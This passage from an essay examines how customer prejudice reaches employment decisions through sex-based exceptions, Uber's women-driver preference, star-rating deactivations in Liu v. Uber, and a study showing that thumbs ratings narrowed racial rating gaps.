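Perkins thinks custom explains a good deal. Judges often justify a BFOQ by appealing to "common sense", which she says can be hard to distinguish from a stereotype. In a 1973 case about a youth detention center in Philadelphia, a Pennsylvania court excused the employer from producing "cold, empirical facts". The court considered it common sense that a troubled girl would usually turn to a woman for help. Perkins accepts that many people would find such reasoning convincing, but she objects that it writes present habits into the law and makes them harder to change.

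Rulings on women's prisons give her some support. After allegations of severe sexual abuse by guards, Michigan reserved about 250 jobs in women's prisons for women. The trial judge found the evidence insufficient, but in 2004 the Sixth Circuit reversed him, partly because he had not deferred enough to prison officials. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit was stricter about a similar policy in San Francisco, holding that figures on sexual misconduct did not prove that all or substantially all male deputies were likely to commit it.

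But a year later the Ninth Circuit upheld women-only posts in Washington State. Officials there had consulted experts and substantiated dozens of instances of abuse, covering every type of job they reserved for women. They had also proposed security cameras, psychological testing and staff training, rather than relying on the guards' sex alone. The San Francisco and Washington rulings suggest that evidence can matter more than custom, at least when judges require it.

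According to Perkins's summary, law professor Kimberly Yuracko thinks courts also consider how much an exception would reduce job opportunities for the excluded sex. Her explanation fits a 1998 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit upheld women-only prison posts partly because the restriction affected few jobs. It fits *Dothard* poorly, since Alabama had closed about three-quarters of its guard posts to women.

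No single principle explains all these results, but the stronger exceptions share three features. They concern the service itself, as when a resident has to accept intimate care or a pilot has to enter Mecca without being killed. They rest on more than a generalization about a group, and they leave the excluded workers with other opportunities. *Dothard* lacks at least the last two features, and the artificial-eye case lacks the first. A current dispute about ride-hailing is harder to classify.

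### Women who ask for women drivers

Uber first let women drivers choose women passengers in Saudi Arabia in 2019. It began testing a broader version, Women Preferences, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Detroit in summer 2025 and expanded it across the US in March 2026, according to AP's *Uber's women-only option goes nationwide in the US*. Women can request a female driver, book one in advance or set a standing preference, and women drivers can ask for women passengers. Lyft has offered a similar program since 2023 that also covers nonbinary people. Both companies stress that the setting is a preference and does not guarantee a match, according to Courthouse News' *Ride-hailing companies sued over gender preference programs* (2025).

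Two male drivers sued Uber in November 2025, and two others sued Lyft. Both companies treat drivers as independent contractors, whom workplace discrimination laws do not cover, so the men sued under California's Unruh Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate by sex. Almond and Ruud's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Unruh Civil Rights Act* (2025) argues that Uber's program costs men rides and reinforces a stereotype that they are more dangerous than women. The two Uber plaintiffs had driver ratings of 4.98 and 5 stars and had completed about 17,000 trips between them. They sought at least $4,000 for each male driver in California, the minimum that the act provides without proof of financial loss.

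Uber replied that the feature "serves a strong and recognized public policy interest in enhancing safety" and that women had long asked for it. AP noted that Uber had received 2,717 reports of sexual assault on US trips in 2021 and 2022. In February 2026, a federal jury ordered the company to pay $8.5 million to a passenger who said a driver had raped her.

Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Men Suing Uber, Lyft Over Women's Safety Feature Bet on Novel Claim* (2026) expected that Uber and Lyft would have to show that no less restrictive measure would protect women. A narrower possible defense relied on Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that classifies drivers as contractors. It forbids companies to refuse a contract because of sex, but Uber and Lyft could argue that giving a man fewer trips is not a refusal.

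No court ruled on the merits of the drivers' claims. Judge Jeffrey S. Ross sent them to arbitration in May 2026, so the drivers could not seek relief for the whole class. He later dismissed the suits without prejudice at the drivers' request, as the Daily Journal's *Uber, Lyft male discrimination proposed class actions dismissed* (2026) reported on September 1. *Uber's Safety Program For Women Biased, Male Riders Say* (Kim, 2026) reports that male passengers filed a proposed class action against Uber in April. No ruling on the merits of that suit had been reported by early December.

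The preference is more closely connected to the service than Pan Am's was. A passenger is buying a safe trip, often alone in a car with a stranger, and she fears being assaulted during it. But the drivers have a serious point about stereotypes. Uber puts the reported assaults at 0.0001% of trips, or about one in a million, so sex is a very crude way to identify a dangerous driver. A passenger can reply that she has no better way and that the harm is grave. However, someone could use crime statistics to make the same argument about race, and Uber could hardly let passengers choose drivers by race.

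Male drivers probably lose less than they allege. They say in their complaint that women drivers can serve all passengers while men can serve only the male half. This would be true only if every woman used the feature and always got a match, which is impossible when women make up about a fifth of drivers and half of passengers. If one in ten women passengers used the feature and got a match, those trips would be 5% of the total, and men would otherwise have driven about four-fifths of them. Men would therefore lose at most about 5% of their trips, and less if they picked up other passengers whom the women drivers were too busy to take.

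Even a small loss falls on men who have done nothing wrong. But without the feature, women face more risk, and some women suing Uber over assaults have argued that the company was negligent for not matching them with women drivers. Sara Lewenstein, an employment lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that Uber could not be both negligent for leaving the feature out and guilty of discrimination for adding it. In principle it could be both, if it had another effective way to protect passengers and used neither that nor the feature. Elizabeth Tippett, a law professor, suggested thorough background checks and better complaint systems, which would put more of the cost on Uber and less on drivers who have given no cause for complaint.

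## Uber's star ratings and the lawsuit against them

A passenger who asks Uber for a woman driver openly states a preference about the driver's sex, so male drivers can challenge it in court. Star ratings also influence who drives, but they don't show why passengers gave them. Uber averages the ratings and may drop a driver whose average falls too low. If some passengers mark drivers down because of their race, the average hides that prejudice in a score that looks neutral. This is called the laundering of bias, and it can also happen when prejudiced ratings go into a model.

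### How an average hides prejudice

*Discriminating Tastes* (Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) describes how Uber's system worked at the time. After each trip, the app asked the passenger to rate the driver from one to five stars. Uber usually averaged a driver's last 500 rated trips, although some drivers received warnings when their average over only 25 or 50 trips dipped. Drivers had to stay above a target of about 4.6, which varied by city and type of service. Uber could suspend or dismiss ("deactivate") those who fell below it. Drivers also needed a high rating to qualify for some guaranteed hourly rates.

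A target of 4.6 leaves little room for low ratings. Many passengers think four stars is a good rating, but a driver who received only fours would be well below the cutoff.

Suppose a driver would average 4.75 if all his passengers rated only his service. Now suppose that 5% of them give him one star out of prejudice. On average, each of those ratings is 3.75 stars lower than it would have been, so his new average is:

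4.75 − 0.05 × 3.75 = 4.56

Uber can now deactivate him. Of the passengers on his 500 trips, 25 acted on prejudice and 475 rated him fairly. Nobody at Uber considered his race. Even 20 prejudiced passengers would have lowered his average to exactly 4.6. A colleague who drives equally well but meets no prejudice averages 4.75 and keeps the job.

Milder prejudice could also bring the driver down to 4.56 if about 19% of passengers each took off one star, and no individual rating would look suspicious. Because the bias is correlated, more ratings would only make the average a more precise measure of the driver's service and his passengers' prejudice combined.

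The average also hides evidence of prejudice. Brenda Chaney, the nursing aide in Indiana, could read "Prefers No Black" on her daily assignment sheet. Uber drivers see only their average and some totals, because Uber does not tell them which passenger gave which rating. Uber can see the individual ratings, but one star from a bigot looks the same as one star from a passenger whose driver ran a red light. A reward model fitted to prejudiced comparisons can similarly hide the prejudice behind them.

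Rosenblat and colleagues could not show in 2016 that Uber's ratings were biased, because they did not have the company's data. They inferred that bias was very likely, based on studies of online markets and of managers' evaluations of their staff, but called it an open empirical question that outsiders were poorly placed to answer. Other researchers have since measured rating bias on other platforms.

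Uber already discounted some ratings for other reasons. It told drivers in some cities that it would ignore ratings from trips with very high surge prices, because passengers were punishing drivers for the fare. *Discrimination by Algorithm* (Cunningham-Parmeter, 2023) notes that Uber later protected drivers from low ratings caused by problems such as traffic, and ignored low ratings from riders who habitually gave them. Uber therefore accepted that a rating could be sincere and still be unfair to the driver. But it is much easier to identify a passenger who gives every driver one star than one who gives one star only to drivers of a certain race.

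It is also unclear whether a prejudiced rating is a mistake. Rosenblat and colleagues point out that stars are supposed to measure passenger satisfaction. A passenger who dislikes being driven by an Asian man may really be dissatisfied, and in that sense his one-star rating is accurate. Removing it requires judging that no one should lose a job over this kind of dissatisfaction. Employment law reflects that judgment when a customer states the preference openly. Thomas Liu's lawsuit tested whether a driver could rely on that law when the preference was hidden in an average rating.

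### Liu's claim and his survey

Liu is Asian, comes from Hawaii and speaks with a slight accent. He drove for Uber in the San Diego area until 2015, when the company deactivated him because his average rating had fallen below 4.6. In 2020 he filed a proposed class action under Title VII and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. He argued that the rating cutoff had a disparate impact on nonwhite drivers, and that Uber engaged in disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, because it kept using the ratings when it knew that passengers were prejudiced.

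Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the case before the two sides had exchanged evidence. At that stage, judges assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask whether they make the claim plausible. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the dismissal in June 2024. Its decision, *Thomas Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024), is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent.

Liu's own experience did not persuade the judges. He said that some riders had canceled after seeing his photograph and others had asked in an unfriendly way where he was from. The cancellations were some sign that riders reacted to his appearance, but they could not have lowered his average rating, because riders who cancel do not rate the driver. The judges thought a few unfriendly questions were too little to explain his average. He also cited a large body of research on prejudice in customer ratings. The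 judges said this research raised "an important concern about rating systems" but did not show what was happening at Uber.

Liu's strongest evidence was a survey. In November 2021 his lawyers emailed about 20,000 Uber drivers they represented and asked their race and whether Uber had deactivated them over their star ratings. About a fifth replied. The share who said they had been deactivated over their ratings was 24.6% among Asian drivers, 24.1% among Black drivers, 17.4% among white drivers, 16.9% among those who identified as Latinx and 24.9% among those who chose "Other". An economist at Rutgers University found the link between race and reported deactivation highly statistically significant.

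The problem was the wording of the question, which asked deactivated drivers whether low star ratings were the reason. The answers could show only what share of deactivated drivers lost their accounts because of ratings. To show a disparate impact, Liu needed the share of all drivers who did. Chhabria invented an example with 100 white and 100 Black drivers to show how much the two figures can differ.

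| | White drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Deactivated over ratings | 5 | 5 |
| Deactivated for other reasons | 15 | 5 |
| Deactivated drivers who would answer yes | 25% | 50% |
| All drivers deactivated over ratings | 5% | 5% |

In this example, Black drivers are twice as likely to answer yes, even though the same number of drivers in each group lost their jobs because of the ratings. The difference arises only because Uber deactivated more white drivers for other reasons.

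Many drivers had also misread the question. The lawyers wrote again to those who had answered no, and just over half replied. Of these, 51.7% said Uber had never deactivated them. This mistake may have made the survey more useful, since a proper comparison would include drivers who were still working. But nobody could tell how many such drivers of each race had answered the question and how many had skipped it because it did not apply to them. The lawyers also conceded that many Hispanic drivers had chosen "Other" because of the term "Latinx", which made the figures for both the "Latinx" and "Other" groups meaningless.

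The judges were right to reject the survey, but it is less clear that Liu should have needed one so early. In its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae*, filed in July 2024, the EEOC urged the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had demanded evidence that plaintiffs normally obtain only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records. Only Uber knew whom it had deactivated and why. The EEOC warned that few workers could ever challenge a practice like this if they had to produce that evidence at the outset.

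The agency cited two earlier cases in which the Ninth Circuit had not required statistics. The judges inferred in one that a language-skills requirement would burden minority applicants, and in the other that an oath of allegiance would burden Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids them to swear loyalty to a government over God. These cases help Liu less than the EEOC suggests, because each rule's effect was nearly obvious, whereas the effect of a rating cutoff depends on how many passengers are prejudiced and how severely they mark drivers down. Still, Liu only had to make his claim plausible, and Chhabria had written that it was "hardly fanciful to suspect" that the practice hurt minority drivers. That seems reason enough to let Liu see the data.

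Discovery alone might not have settled the matter, since Uber, according to Cunningham-Parmeter, does not record its drivers' race. But with access to the company's records, Liu's experts could have asked a random sample of current and former drivers their race and compared the answers with the drivers' actual ratings and deactivations. His lawyers could not do this with a mailing list of their own clients.

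### Why knowing about the bias was not enough

Liu's claim of intentional discrimination rested partly on Uber's explanation for why, for years, it did not let passengers tip through the app. According to Liu's complaint, which the EEOC quotes, Uber said that passengers discriminate against racial minorities, so tipping would lower minority drivers' pay. Uber later allowed tips. Liu argued that if Uber knew passengers would be prejudiced when they tipped, it also knew they would be prejudiced when they rated drivers, yet it kept using the ratings to decide which drivers lost their jobs.

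The Ninth Circuit replied that to prove intentional discrimination, a plaintiff has to show a discriminatory motive, not just that the employer knew its policy would harm a protected group. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court had similarly distinguished between choosing a policy "because of" its effect on a group and choosing it "in spite of" that effect. On this view, Uber used star ratings because they were a cheap way to supervise a huge workforce, and it would have deactivated a white driver with the same average.

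This differs from the customer-preference cases, in which an employer's lack of ill will was no defense, because those employers used race or sex themselves. Chaney's nursing home considered its aides' race when assigning them to residents, and Pan Am considered its applicants' sex. Uber considered only the driver's rating. A passenger who gives one star because of a driver's race cannot deactivate the driver, and Uber, which can, does not have that motive. A driver's claim will therefore usually fail if it requires the same party to have both the motive and the power to deactivate.

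Rosenblat and colleagues predicted in 2016 that a disparate-impact claim against a rating cutoff would probably fail, even though such a claim does not require proof of intent. Title VII might not cover Uber's drivers, since the company treats them as contractors. Uber could also defend its ratings as job-related and necessary to the business, since they measure service and let it manage drivers it never meets. The driver would then have to show that Uber could meet the same need in a less discriminatory way. The driver would also need data that only Uber has. The lack of data was enough to defeat Liu's claim, and the appeals judges did not discuss Title VII coverage or business necessity.

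Flake (2018), in *When Should Employers Be Liable for Factoring Biased Customer Feedback*, adds that Title VII does not allow compensatory or punitive damages for disparate impact, so lawyers have little reason to take these cases. He cites a study in which plaintiffs had at least partial success in about 25% of disparate-impact cases in trial courts and 19% on appeal, compared with about 35% in employment discrimination cases generally. Large employers have enough workers for a statistical comparison, but a doctor who loses her job at a small clinic over sexist patient surveys could almost never show a statistically significant pattern.

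### Three proposals for holding firms responsible

Several law professors have proposed ways to close this gap. Noah Zatz argued in 2009 that an employer should not be able to "launder" discriminatory intent out of a decision by basing it on a customer's feedback. His model borrows from accommodation law, under which an employer can owe a worker help with a problem the employer did not cause. As Flake summarizes it, the worker would have to show that she was harmed at work because of a protected characteristic and that there is some basis for holding the employer responsible. She would not have to show that the employer itself was prejudiced. But Flake thinks the model would cover only feedback that is openly discriminatory, which star ratings almost never are.

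Flake proposes a negligence test instead. A court would ask whether the employer knew, or reasonably should have known, that the feedback was biased and, if so, whether it took reasonable steps to prevent or correct the problem. Judges already use a similar standard when one employee harasses another. Flake mainly objects that the present law rewards ignorance. An employer who reads a patient's comment that women should not be doctors, and then uses that patient's score against a doctor, can be liable, but one who collects only numbers, and so never sees the comment, is much less likely to be.

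Cunningham-Parmeter starts from the rule that a company is automatically responsible when a supervisor fires someone because of race, even if the company had forbidden it, because the supervisor is using power the company gave him. He argues that a company gives customers the same power when its app automatically deactivates workers whose average rating falls below a cutoff. He calls these customers "action managers" and would make the firm strictly liable for their discrimination, however careful it had been. He calls customers whose ratings only inform a manager's decision "advisory clients". The firm would be liable for their prejudice only if that prejudice influenced the decision, for example because the manager adopted their ratings without checking them.

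The driver whose average fell from 4.75 to 4.56 would fare differently under each proposal.

| Proposal | What he would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Zatz's accommodation model | He lost his job because of race, and Uber should bear responsibility | Uncertain, because the prejudice was hidden |
| Flake's negligence test | Uber should have known of the bias and did too little about it | Depends on what Uber did to check its ratings |
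| Cunningham-Parmeter's split | Passengers discriminated on purpose, and their ratings triggered an automatic deactivation | Uber is liable, however careful it was |

One weakness in comparing a passenger to a manager is that no single passenger fired this driver, since one unfair rating out of 500 lowers the average by less than 0.01. The 25 prejudiced passengers caused the firing together, without knowing about one another. Cunningham-Parmeter can answer that Title VII requires only that race was a motivating factor in the decision, not that one person caused it alone. But the driver would still have to prove that those passengers discriminated on purpose, and many people who mark down minority drivers may not realize that race affects their ratings.

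Flake's test works better for unconscious prejudice because it depends on what the firm should have known, not on what its passengers intended. Its weakness is that it's unclear how much knowledge is enough. Uber's remarks about tipping suggest that it knew about prejudice among passengers in general, but a court might still find that it had no reason to doubt any particular driver's ratings. The test would work best if judges expected a firm that knew of a general risk to look for bias, so that it could not plead ignorance if it never looked.

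### Finding and removing biased ratings

All three proposals would give firms a reason to look for prejudice in their ratings, and Cunningham-Parmeter recommends three methods for dealing with it. The simplest is to hide the worker's identity. An Instacart customer does not need to see the name or face of the person who delivers the groceries, and Airbnb stopped showing hosts a guest's photograph before they accept a booking. Hiding identity prevents the bias from arising, but it cannot work for drivers, who share a car with the passengers who rate them.

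Firms can also check low ratings by asking customers to explain them or by comparing them with other evidence, such as records of lateness or sales. Uber has used the sensors in drivers' phones to detect harsh braking and acceleration, so it could compare a complaint about dangerous driving with the data from that trip. Rosenblat and colleagues warn that this means watching drivers more closely, and that it captures only what a sensor can measure. Phone sensors can't show, for example, whether a driver was unfriendly.

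The third method is to audit the raters. Software can scan written comments for slurs and flag accounts that give low scores mainly to members of one group. Cunningham-Parmeter argues that this is easier than proving prejudice in an ordinary workplace, because a regular Uber customer rates dozens of drivers, while a boss may make only a few promotions a year.

Even dozens of ratings may be too few to show that a passenger is biased. Suppose a passenger has rated 30 drivers, ten of whom were Black, and has given four low ratings, three of them to Black drivers. If all the drivers gave equally good service and the passenger ignored race, at least three of the four low ratings would go to Black drivers about 10% of the time. A firm that flagged every passenger with such a record would therefore accuse many fair ones. It would also miss passengers who take off a star only now and then, although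 enough of these ratings could lead to a driver losing his job.

Bias of this kind is easier to see across many ratings. A firm with millions of them could compare drivers of different races who had similar records for punctuality and safe driving. It would have to collect data on race, which Cunningham-Parmeter admits would intrude on workers' privacy. If it found a gap, it would know something was wrong but not which ratings to drop. Rosenblat and colleagues mention correcting the gap directly by raising the averages of drivers from the affected groups. That carries its own legal risk. Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race when they hire or promote. Star ratings may not count as tests, but a driver whose average wasn't raised could still claim disparate treatment.

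Cunningham-Parmeter also answers three objections to making firms liable. One is that customers might stop giving honest low ratings for fear of being called racist. He replies that the firm can ignore the ratings of accounts it has flagged without telling the customers. This is a good answer, and it also makes false alarms less harmful, since a fair passenger who is wrongly flagged loses only his influence over an average. The firm would still need to act on his reports of dangerous driving.

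The second objection is that nobody can prove why a customer gave one star. He points out that courts rarely have direct proof of motive in discrimination cases and usually infer it from how someone treats comparable people. That works when a customer has a long and lopsided rating record, but it does little to help a driver who lost his job because many passengers were each slightly biased.

The last objection is that it is unfair to hold firms liable for the prejudice of people they do not control. Cunningham-Parmeter answers that firms design these systems, decide what happens to workers with low scores and save money on supervisors. This answer is persuasive for an automatic cutoff, because Uber chose both to set the cutoff and to rely on passengers' ratings. It is weaker for a firm that tried seriously to find bias and failed, which is a reason to prefer Flake's test to strict liability.

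### Newer rules on rating-based dismissal

Federal policy has since moved away from the EEOC's position in Liu's case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law. The EEOC then decided that by the end of September it would close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Congress has not repealed the disparate-impact provision, so workers can still sue on their own, and state laws such as California's still apply. The EEOC also restated that year that customer preference does not excuse discrimination. A firm that openly obeys a prejudiced customer therefore still risks EEOC action, but the risk is much lower for a firm that averages the same customer's ratings.

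Some governments have regulated deactivation directly. These rules can protect drivers whether or not they are employees, and drivers do not have to prove that anyone was prejudiced. Seattle's ordinance, in force since January 2025, requires a company's reasons for deactivating app-based workers to be reasonably related to the company's safe and efficient operation. It does not allow deactivation based solely on a figure derived from aggregate customer ratings, though a company may still be able to use a driver's average rating alongside other evidence. Liu's deactivation would have been hard to defend under this ordinance.

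Uber and Instacart challenged the ordinance, arguing among other things that it violated their freedom of speech. A federal judge declined to suspend it while the case went on, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2025. New York City's Local Law 52 restricts the deactivation of ride-hailing drivers, but a court blocked it in July 2026.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, and it gives the worker a right to an explanation and a review. Platforms must also regularly assess how their automated systems affect workers, including whether those systems treat workers equally. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

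Under Cunningham-Parmeter's scheme, requiring a human decision would turn passengers from action managers into advisory clients. That helps only if the person deciding sees more than the driver's average rating. A reviewer who sees only an average of 4.56 and a cutoff of 4.6 can't tell that 25 passengers objected to the driver's race. The regular assessments are more likely to reveal the problem because they can compare the ratings of many drivers.

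## A home-services platform that replaced stars with thumbs

A platform can change how it asks for ratings so that less prejudice enters the average, rather than looking for biased ratings afterward. One company that sends workers to customers' homes replaced its five-star scale with a choice between thumbs up and thumbs down. *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings and pay of white and non-white workers before and after the switch. Franklin reports in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that the researchers had data on 100,759 jobs and 69,971 ratings in the United States and Canada. They kept the company's name confidential.

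### How 0.07 stars became 9% of pay

Under the star system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. About 85% of customers gave five stars, so the gap came from a small share of the ratings. Non-white workers fell 0.28 stars short of a perfect average, a third more than the 0.21 for white workers.

The company used ratings to calculate pay, so this small gap cost workers money. Franklin describes income brackets in which a tenth of a star, or even less, could lower a worker's pay for identical work. Suppose the company paid $40 a job to workers who averaged at least 4.75 stars and $36.40 to everyone else. A worker at 4.72 would earn 9% less than a worker at 4.79, although their ratings differed by only 1.5%. These brackets are invented, but the 9% comes from Botelho and colleagues, who found that non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned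 for the same work. At that rate, a worker who would otherwise make $40,000 a year would lose $3,600. Uber's 4.6 cutoff also magnified small differences, because a driver just below it could lose the job.

The company then switched from stars to thumbs without announcing the change. Afterward, both groups received the top rating about 95% of the time, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism*. JBHE's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work* gives the exact figures as 95.9% for white workers and 95.4% for non-white workers, although Franklin attributes them to the later experiments. The pay gap also closed. The key findings in Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* report an end to the disparity only for new workers.

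### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Customers did not choose the new scale and had no warning of it, so the results can't be explained by fairer customers picking thumbs. Botelho and colleagues also looked at the ratings gap between two groups of workers, as well as the level of their ratings. Anything that affected all workers alike, such as a busy season or a price rise, would leave that gap unchanged.

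The comparison is less able to rule out a change that happened at the same time as the switch and affected one group more. For example, if non-white workers with low ratings had left the platform around then, those who stayed would have had better ratings on average, whatever the scale.

The pay result is also harder to interpret than the ratings. A pay formula based on average stars wouldn't work with thumbs, so the company presumably had to change it. Both groups received the top rating about 95% of the time, so many formulas would pay them nearly the same. Pay may have evened out partly because the ratings no longer did much to separate good workers from mediocre ones.

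Nor can company records fully establish that the two groups did equally good work. The researchers ran experiments to settle that.

### Experiments with identical work

Online participants used either stars or thumbs to rate identical work by white or non-white workers. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. The first experiment had 652 participants and also measured what psychologists call modern racist beliefs, which *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* defines as a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality.

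On the Modern Racism Scale, the standard questionnaire for such beliefs, people rate how strongly they agree with seven statements, including "Discrimination against Blacks is no longer a problem in the U.S." Someone could agree with that statement because they are badly informed rather than hostile. But scores do correlate with reluctance to hire Black applicants, according to *Sexism, racism, and nationalism*, a paper on the 2016 US election, although one of the statements may partly capture economic conservatism.

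Participants with stronger modern racist beliefs were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings when they used stars. Their beliefs had less effect when they used thumbs. The work was identical, so differences in quality can't explain this result.

Two further experiments, with 1,435 and 528 participants, examined why the thumbs helped. In one test, the researchers kept the five stars but told some participants to focus only on whether the work was good or bad. Among participants with stronger modern racist beliefs, those given this instruction rated non-white workers more favorably than those who weren't. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, Katherine DeCelles, one of the researchers, calls this the most interesting discovery. It suggests that what raters focus on matters at least as much as how many rating options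 they have.

### Did customers judge differently, or did the scale hide their bias?

A customer can take off one star and still think of four stars as a good rating, but to mark a worker down with a thumbs-down, the customer has to call good work bad. Botelho and colleagues argue that the thumbs system leaves less room for subtle prejudice because the customer only has to decide whether the worker did the job well.

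The switch to thumbs may work because customers judge the work more fairly when they face a simpler question, or because customers who still think slightly less of a non-white worker have no button for expressing it. A worker whose pay depends only on the ratings would benefit equally either way. But in the second case the prejudice would remain and could affect whom customers hire again or what they write in a review.

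The experiment with instructions supports the first explanation, because participants could still have taken off a star but did so less often. The platform's figures allow another rough check. Rice Business reports that white workers' share of five-star ratings was 3.5 to 3.9 percentage points higher. If non-white workers had received four stars in place of each of those fives, the two averages would have differed by about 0.04 stars. They differed by 0.07, so non-white workers must also have received more ratings of three stars or lower, roughly one to three more per hundred ratings.

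If the company had kept its old ratings and counted four and five stars as thumbs up, a gap of one to three points would have remained, compared with about half a point on the actual thumbs scale. This suggests that the switch did more than merge the top two ratings. The comparison is only suggestive because the figures are rounded and may not all adjust for the same things, and a customer who gives three stars might well choose thumbs up.

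A university's experience gives more support to the second explanation. Rotman Insights Hub's *Can we fix unconscious bias in hiring* describes a study by Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik of a professional school that changed its teaching ratings from a 10-point to a six-point scale. In the most male-dominated subjects, men had received the top mark 31.4% of the time and women 19.5%. On the new scale, the figures were 41.2% and 41.7%. Rivera and Tilcsik found the same pattern when they had students rate a lecture transcript and randomly varied the lecturer's gender and the scale. They caution that the new scale limits the expression of bias but does not eliminate it. Tilcsik says gender bias is especially strong when people try to distinguish brilliant from very good performance, and a six-point scale makes that distinction harder to record.

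A six-point scale still leaves plenty of room for a slightly lower mark, so the number of options can't be the only explanation. Raters may associate a ten out of ten, but not a six out of six, with brilliance.

Under either explanation, thumbs give workers little protection against strong prejudice. The Uber driver in the earlier example could lose his job because many passengers were mildly prejudiced or because 5% were strongly prejudiced. If Uber had used thumbs, most of the mildly prejudiced passengers would probably have given him a thumbs up, but the strongly prejudiced 5% would have given him a thumbs down, lowering his approval rate by about five points.

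### How much information the thumbs lose

The detail lost in the switch to thumbs seems to matter more than the researchers think. Franklin reports that they consider it largely irrelevant because 85% of customers already gave five stars, but the other 15% of ratings carried most of the information about who did worse work. Only about 5% of ratings on the thumbs scale are negative.

If a typical worker has an 85% chance of getting five stars on each job, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect record after 20 ratings is about 4%. With a 95.5% chance of a thumbs up on each job, it rises to 40%. Under the thumbs system, two in five typical workers would therefore be indistinguishable by their ratings from the best worker on the platform after 20 jobs.

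Some of the detail lost in the switch to thumbs was not worth keeping. One customer might give four stars for excellent work where another would give five, and part of the difference was prejudice. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, note that inflated ratings already leave platforms with much less information for telling workers apart. They examine a different remedy, changing what each level of the scale means, and analyze a randomized trial on an online labor platform. Customers who read ratings may not miss the detail much either. According to *Aggregation processes in customer rating systems*, earlier research found that people tend to lump four and five stars together as positive and one and two stars as negative.

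The loss matters more to a company that uses ratings to decide pay or allocate work. Botelho and colleagues suggest that companies needing more detail replace the single overall rating with several well-defined yes-or-no questions. A cleaning company could ask whether the worker arrived on time, whether they finished every room and whether they broke anything. According to Rotman Insights Hub, DeCelles also suggests that platforms audit their ratings regularly and let customers give detailed feedback that doesn't affect pay.

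Changing the scale has a big practical advantage over the methods for catching biased Uber passengers. The company doesn't have to work out which customers are prejudiced or adjust anyone's score by race. It would still need data on workers' race to find out whether the change had worked.

### Other platforms show smaller or different gaps

TaskRabbit, a marketplace for errands and household jobs, was already using thumbs when Hannák, Wagner and colleagues collected its worker profiles in late 2015. Their paper, *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), still reported a racial gap in ratings. White workers averaged 0.98 on a scale from zero to one, and Black workers averaged 0.97. The difference was statistically significant after the researchers accounted for experience and recent activity.

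The one-point gap means that Black workers received about 50% more thumbs down than white workers did. TaskRabbit also gave "Elite" status to active workers with 98% positive reviews, so the gap could affect whether workers near that threshold qualified. A thumbs scale with a strict threshold can therefore have the same problem as a star scale with pay brackets.

The TaskRabbit result is closer to the Nature study's than it first appears. The home-services platform had a gap of about half a point after the switch, if JBHE's figures are right, and TaskRabbit had a gap of one point. "Eliminated" is best read as meaning that the home-services platform's gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Hannák and colleagues could not measure how well anyone did the work or control for where customers lived, and they warn that they can't determine what caused the gap from their data. TaskRabbit is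 a reason to doubt that thumbs always remove bias, but it doesn't show that they failed to reduce it there.

Hannák and colleagues found a larger gap on Fiverr, where customers buy online services such as logo design and rate them from one to five. White workers averaged 3.3 and Black workers 3.0, but their medians were 4.8 and 4.6. The averages are so much lower apparently because they count unrated workers as zero. The median for workers without a profile picture was 0.0, which isn't a possible rating. The medians are a better guide to the gap, since Black workers also received fewer reviews and part of the 0.3-point difference in averages may exist because more of them had no ratings.

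Such comparisons are usually hard to interpret because lower ratings might reflect worse work. To address this, Hekman, Aquino and colleagues took objective measures of performance into account in *An Examination of Whether and How Racial and Gender Biases Influence Customer Satisfaction* (2010). They studied doctors' patients, ran a laboratory experiment set in a bookstore, and studied country clubs. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, patients were less satisfied with women and non-white doctors than with white men who performed equally well.

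The study of doctors used more than 10,000 patient ratings. Black Enterprise reported that patients who received emails from their doctor rated the doctor as more competent and approachable, but only if the doctor was a white man. This is worse than a fixed penalty, because women and non-white doctors got no credit for the same extra effort. A company that corrected for bias by adding the same amount to each of these doctors' scores would still reward them too little for improving.

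In the bookstore experiment, Hekman and colleagues also found that participants' unconscious racial and gender biases influenced how they rated the store itself. Some employers use this kind of rating to judge workers. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a restaurant chain that evaluated servers by asking customers how likely they were to recommend the restaurant, from 0 to 10. Cold food or a noisy room could therefore lower a server's score, whether or not the diner was prejudiced.

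*Simulation Experiments on (the Absence of) Ratings Bias in Reputation Systems* (2018) reports an absence of racial and gender bias in five-star ratings. The GroupLens researchers had expected to demonstrate such bias easily, and their results surprised them enough that they repeated the experiments. The finding is evidence against assuming that every star rating is biased.

But an experiment can easily miss a gap as small as the one on the home-services platform. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, which is plausible when 85% are fives, a simple comparison needs nearly 1,600 ratings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.07 stars. Botelho and colleagues add that people in online studies often know that researchers are watching them and may hide their prejudice. Their field data comes from one company and covers only male workers, and they ask for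 replication.

### Close comparisons between AI answers

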